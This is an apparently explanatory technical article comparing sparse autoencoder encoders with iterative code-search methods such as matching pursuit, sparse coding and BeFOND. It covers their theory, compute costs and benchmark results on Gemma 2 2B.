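The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best sparse codes that a search could find. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an ordinary SAE encoder must have this gap under certain conditions. There are *N* features, of which up to *K* can be active at once, with *K* at least 2. The features combine linearly into an activation with *d* entries, where *d* is smaller than *N* but at least *K* log(*N*/*K*), and the combination roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Under these conditions, a search can recover the features exactly, apart from their signs.

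The proof shows that a ReLU encoder cannot do the same:

1. When only feature *i* is active, latent *i* must have the correct positive pre-activation, and every other latent must have a pre-activation of zero or less.
2. Pre-activations add up. When features *i* and *j* are both active, latent *i*'s pre-activation is the sum of its values for each feature alone. For that sum to be correct, feature *j* alone must give latent *i* exactly zero.
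3. This holds for every pair, so the *N* features must produce *N* independent patterns of pre-activations. But the encoder computes them from only *d* numbers, which allow at most *d* independent patterns, and *d* is smaller than *N*.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, an encoder can still recover most of the codes that occur in typical data. The theorem also does not quantify the gap.

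The experiment used synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than the SAE's encoder, and optimising each code separately did best. But when each method had to learn its own dictionary, optimising the codes on the SAE's dictionary gave about the same recovery as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which also optimises the codes during training, did over 10% better.

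One study trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 Small. In an automated interpretability test, the SAE and a sparse coding method with 100 steps both had median F1 scores of about 0.6, compared with 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. The sparse coding method was not well tuned, and the average L0 ranged from about 19 to 36. Like the SAE, the hidden-layer encoder computes each code in one pass, but that pass takes about 11 times as many FLOPs, so counting passes is not enough to match inference budgets.

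### How iterative methods find a code

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a post by David Chanin from December 2025, describes the procedure for an SAE:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add that latent to the code and remove its direction from the residual.
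4. Repeat until the error is small enough, the same latent keeps coming up, or the search reaches a maximum number of steps.

In the two-feature example, the search selects the first latent with a value of 2 and stops because nothing is left to reconstruct. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one-pass designs favour dictionaries whose directions are nearly at right angles, while matching pursuit can handle correlated features.

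Sparse coding adjusts all the latents together. It looks for the non-negative code that minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents. Each step is

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; z + \eta\,D^{\top}(x - b - Dz) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

where *D* is the decoder matrix, *b* is its offset and η is the step size. The step reconstructs the activation, compares the remaining error with every direction, and then reduces every latent slightly. The table applies it to the two-feature example, starting from zero with η = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and no offset.

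| Steps | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 1.88 | 0 |

After ten steps both latents are still active, so stopping there gives an L0 of 2 instead of 1. The number of steps can therefore change a dictionary's realised sparsity. With more steps the first latent approaches 1.9, slightly below its true value of 2, because the penalty shrinks it. Choi and colleagues correct this shrinkage in ConSDL by refitting the active latents without the penalty. They also use FISTA, a faster version of the iterative procedure above.

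BeFOND, the method that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduced in October 2026, has no encoder. It treats each latent as either present or absent, and stores the log-odds *u*ᵢ that latent *i* is present. The corresponding probability is *r*ᵢ. If the noise has unit variance, each step changes the log-odds in proportion to

$$d_i^{\top}\Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j d_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d_i \rVert^2 - \beta\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})$$

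The first term measures how well direction *i* matches the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain. The second sets how strong that match has to be, and the third pulls the log-odds back towards a reference value from earlier in the search. On Gemma, BeFOND runs ten steps, keeps the latents with probabilities above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero.

These are natural-gradient updates, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. BeFOND uses the same principle to learn its dictionary. In ordinary gradient training, a latent that is active on one input in 1,000 gets an average update a tenth as large as a latent that is active on one input in 100. BeFOND's rule compensates for this, and in an idealised case it learns rare and common features at the same rate. BeFOND's results therefore reflect a new way of learning dictionaries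 as well as a new way of finding codes.

### Counting operations per input

An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation of *d* entries by *m* sets of weights. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so encoding one activation takes about 2*dm* FLOPs. The next table gives approximate counts for the other methods.

| Method | FLOPs per input | Equivalent encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 2*dm* | 1 |
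| Matching pursuit with *s* latents | 2*dms* | *s* |
| Sparse coding with *T* steps | 4*dmT* | 2*T* |
| BeFOND with *T* steps | 2*dm* + 4*dmT* | 2*T* + 1 |

Sparse coding and BeFOND use the whole dictionary twice per step, once to reconstruct the activation and once to compare the error with every direction. Ten BeFOND steps therefore take about as much arithmetic as 21 encoder passes. For Gemma 2 2B with 524,288 latents, this is about 51 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2.4 billion for an encoder pass. Running the language model up to its middle layer takes about 2 billion.

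Efficient software can reduce these counts. Sparse coding can skip inactive latents when it reconstructs the activation, which saves up to half the work. Matching pursuit can avoid repeated scans of the dictionary by storing the overlap between every pair of directions. At four bytes per number, the stored overlaps take about 4 gigabytes for 32,768 latents but more than a terabyte for 524,288.

O'Neill and colleagues give similar formulas, counting 4*dm* + *m* FLOPs for an SAE to encode and decode one input. Optimising the code for *T* steps takes *dm* + *m* + *T*(4*dm* + 2*d* + 11*m*) FLOPs, so ten steps take about ten times as many as encoding and decoding once. For training, their forward and backward passes total about 13*dm*, close to the 12*dm* per token that Mudide and colleagues estimated. O'Neill and colleagues' formula for sparse coding inference is less reliable because it counts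 the multiplication by the dictionary once in total instead of once per input, which makes the FLOP count far too low for a large dataset.

### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

BeFOND's developers compared it with three other methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 524,288 latents and was trained on 50 million tokens. The mean-field method also searches for each code, but it learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. The last row gives training time on eight H200 graphics processors.

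| | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10 steps | 1 pass | 1 pass | 20 steps |
| RAVEL | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.685 |
| One-latent probing | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.751 |
| Five-latent probing | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| Seconds per million training tokens | 989 | 70 | 77 | 78 |

These scores are averages over three training runs for BeFOND and five for each of the others. BeFOND's leads of 0.079 over BatchTopK on RAVEL and 0.015 over Matryoshka on one-latent probing are much larger than the variation between its runs, and larger than the noise that Chanin's audit found in these tests. Its lead of 0.003 on five-latent probing is only weak evidence of an advantage. BeFOND led on RAVEL at every width, but its lead on one-latent probing was only 0.003 at 16,384 latents.

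The mean-field method took twice as many steps and scored below both one-pass designs, so searching for each code was not enough to produce these gains. Sparsity may also have differed. The BatchTopK dictionary had a target L0 of 800, and the Matryoshka dictionaries had targets of 200 for probing and 400 for RAVEL. The developers list no L0 for BeFOND beside these scores, so readers cannot tell how closely its sparsity matched theirs.

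The number of steps needed depends on the task. When the developers varied the number from 1 to 40, probing scores peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps. A team that only wants to classify text may therefore need far fewer than ten.

BeFOND also reached the one-latent probing score of a Gemma Scope dictionary, 0.7735, after about 6 million training tokens. Google DeepMind trained that dictionary on 8 billion, over 1,000 times as many. But the two used different preprocessing. BeFOND's developers whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, and used 500 million tokens to fit this transformation. Counting those tokens lowers the ratio to about 16. The whitened BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also roughly matched Gemma Scope's score after 50 million training tokens, so much of the saving may not be specific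 to BeFOND.

The saving also disappears when measured in time instead of tokens. At the measured speeds, BeFOND would take about 99 minutes to process 6 million tokens, while BatchTopK would process all 50 million in about 58 minutes. BeFOND's full run would take nearly 14 hours. The developers timed each method only once, over the first million tokens, so these are rough projections.

A fairer test would give BatchTopK the same training time, which is enough for about 700 million tokens. That might not close the RAVEL gap, because the Gemma Scope dictionary scored only 0.756 after 8 billion tokens. The comparison is indirect, since Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and different preprocessing, but it suggests that longer training alone does not explain BeFOND's lead.

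### When a cheap dictionary becomes expensive

The total cost of a dictionary is its training cost *F* plus its cost per input *c* times the number of inputs *n*:

$$C(n) = F + cn$$

Suppose dictionary 1 is cheaper to train than dictionary 2 but more expensive to use. Their total costs are equal when

$$F_1 + c_1 n = F_2 + c_2 n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^{*} = \frac{F_2 - F_1}{c_1 - c_2}$$

Beyond *n*\* inputs, dictionary 1 no longer uses less total compute. If training it did not take less compute, it never has an advantage.

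BeFOND's 6-million-token dictionary and the Gemma Scope dictionary have the same width and about the same one-latent probing score, so we can compare their compute in units of *dm*. BeFOND took 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, so we roughly estimate its training compute at 14 × 12*dm*, or 168*dm*, per token.

- BeFOND's training costs 6 million × 168*dm*, or about 1 billion *dm*, and each input costs 42*dm*.
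- Gemma Scope's training costs 8 billion × 12*dm*, or 96 billion *dm*, and each input costs 2*dm*.

The break-even point is (96 − 1) billion / (42 − 2), or about 2.4 billion inputs. Including the compute used to run Gemma to collect the training activations raises it to about 2.7 billion. A service that encodes a billion tokens a day would reach either figure on its third day. If two BeFOND steps were enough for probing, the compute per input would fall to 10*dm* and the break-even point would rise to about 12 billion.

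BatchTopK is a tougher comparison for BeFOND because it reached a similar score after 50 million tokens, using only 0.6 billion *dm* of training compute. BeFOND's training used 1 billion *dm*, so its total compute is higher from the first input. The result depends heavily on choosing the rival that reaches the same score with the least compute.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* describes a method that builds a dictionary from activations, adding one when matching pursuit cannot reconstruct it well enough from the existing entries. Training takes 1% of the time that an SAE needs, which made it practical to build dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

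Suppose training an SAE on 500 million tokens takes 6 billion *dm* operations, and building an ITDA dictionary of the same width takes 1% of that. If matching pursuit scans the dictionary for each of 40 latents, it takes 80*dm* operations per input. The ITDA dictionary then loses its compute advantage after about 76 million inputs. A study of a few thousand documents would stay well below that number, but a monitor that runs all the time would eventually exceed it.

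In the customer email example there is no break-even point, because A takes more compute both to train and to use. Suppose the two dictionaries have equal widths, each of A's passes takes 2*dm* of compute, and the team encodes every token of a million 200-token emails. Training and use together would take 10 billion *dm* for A and 1.6 billion *dm* for B, so A would need about six times the compute for one extra point of accuracy. If the probe used only the last token of each email, there would be a million inputs, and nearly all the compute would go to training.

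A dictionary that needs a compute-intensive search for probing may need no extra compute for steering if the team only adds a fixed multiple of one of its directions.

### Better codes on a fixed dictionary

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the one-pass encoders of SAEs with a search did not fix the SAEs, which suggests that these encoders are not the main weakness. They generated data from known features and tested the SAEs on combinations that did not occur in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test data paired 1 with 3.

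The SAEs recovered the features poorly on the new combinations. Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary did not fix this, but running it on the true dictionary gave nearly perfect recovery. FISTA could therefore find the right codes when given the right directions, but the SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which searches for codes throughout training, found better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

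Choi and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA in an experiment on artificial data. The results show how the benefit of a search depends on the dictionary. Both code recovery columns give the correlation with the true codes.

| SAE and width | Match to true directions | Code recovery, encoder | Code recovery, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
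| TopK, 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The search recovered most of what the encoder missed when the directions were nearly correct, but did not help when they were mostly wrong. It also changed the L0 of the ReLU codes, so part of the gain for those SAEs may come from the change in sparsity.

BeFOND's tests on artificial data also suggest that training matters as much as inference. On a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent for every feature, BeFOND's directions had an average similarity of 0.898 to the true ones, compared with 0.536 for BatchTopK. But a training recipe designed to prevent inactive latents raised BatchTopK to 0.812 in a single run, with no change to its one-pass encoder. A similar change raised JumpReLU from 0.484 to 0.861. BeFOND still scored highest, with 200 inference steps, but the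 training changes closed most of the gap without a search at inference.

### Iterative methods on language models

Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. According to the summary in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. Chanin recommended against using them as a first choice for practical interpretability.

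Choi and colleagues' results support this for language models. With a target L0 of 128 on Pythia-160M, one-latent probes had an average AUROC of 0.67 for matching pursuit SAEs and 0.73 for BatchTopK. But on the image model CLIP, matching pursuit scored higher on a different measure (0.49 versus 0.45), so the result may not hold for every kind of model. ConSDL only matched BatchTopK's one-latent score on Pythia. Its main benefit was that separate training runs learned more similar dictionaries.

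Refining the codes of existing SAEs has had mixed results. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Sun, Wang and Hu found that refinement improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK dictionaries but barely changed their probing scores. But on Pythia-160M, more search during inference generally improved interventions on the model's output. Similarly, extra steps improved BeFOND's results on RAVEL more than on probing.

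Sun and colleagues also proposed locally amortised inference, which replaces the SAE's single shared encoder with encoders for groups of latents. This is meant to give some of the benefits of a search without repeated steps. On Gemma it eliminated dead latents but scored below a standard SAE on the same probes.

Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that better codes for a dictionary do not necessarily represent the intended concepts. Bricken and colleagues preferred simple encoders partly to avoid features that the model cannot access, but O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a language model builds its activations through many layers of computation. Interpretability scores cannot show whether the model uses a feature, because a feature it never uses can still be easy to describe. BeFOND's higher RAVEL score is more relevant, because it depends on how edits change the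 model's answers.

### The swap test

The team can run each dictionary with each inference method to find out whether A's lead comes from its directions or its ten passes. The original comparison includes only two of the four combinations, A with ten passes and B with one. The accuracies for the other two combinations in this table are invented.

| | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 89.8% | 91.0% |
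| Dictionary B | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Here the extra passes add 1.2 points for A and 1.1 for B, while the dictionaries differ by no more than 0.2 points with the same inference method. A's lead would then come from the passes, and the team could get the same benefit by refining B's codes. If B instead stayed at 90.0% with ten passes and A fell to 90.0% with one, the improvement would require both A's dictionary and the extra passes.

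A search can change L0, so for a fair test the team should adjust the penalty or threshold until all four combinations have similar sparsity on the emails. It should also use validation data to choose the number of steps for each dictionary. B's encoder was trained together with B, so it would not work with A. If A has no encoder of its own, the team has to train one while keeping A's directions fixed, and include that training in the budget.

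BeFOND's published scores on Gemma also leave out two of the four combinations, BatchTopK's dictionary with BeFOND's search and BeFOND's dictionary with a trained encoder. Every search starts from the same probabilities, so BeFOND's first step is equivalent to a one-pass encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights. When the number of steps was varied, probing scores peaked within a few steps, so a trained encoder on BeFOND's dictionary might keep much of its probing advantage with about a twentieth of the inference compute. The RAVEL advantage seems more likely to need the longer search.
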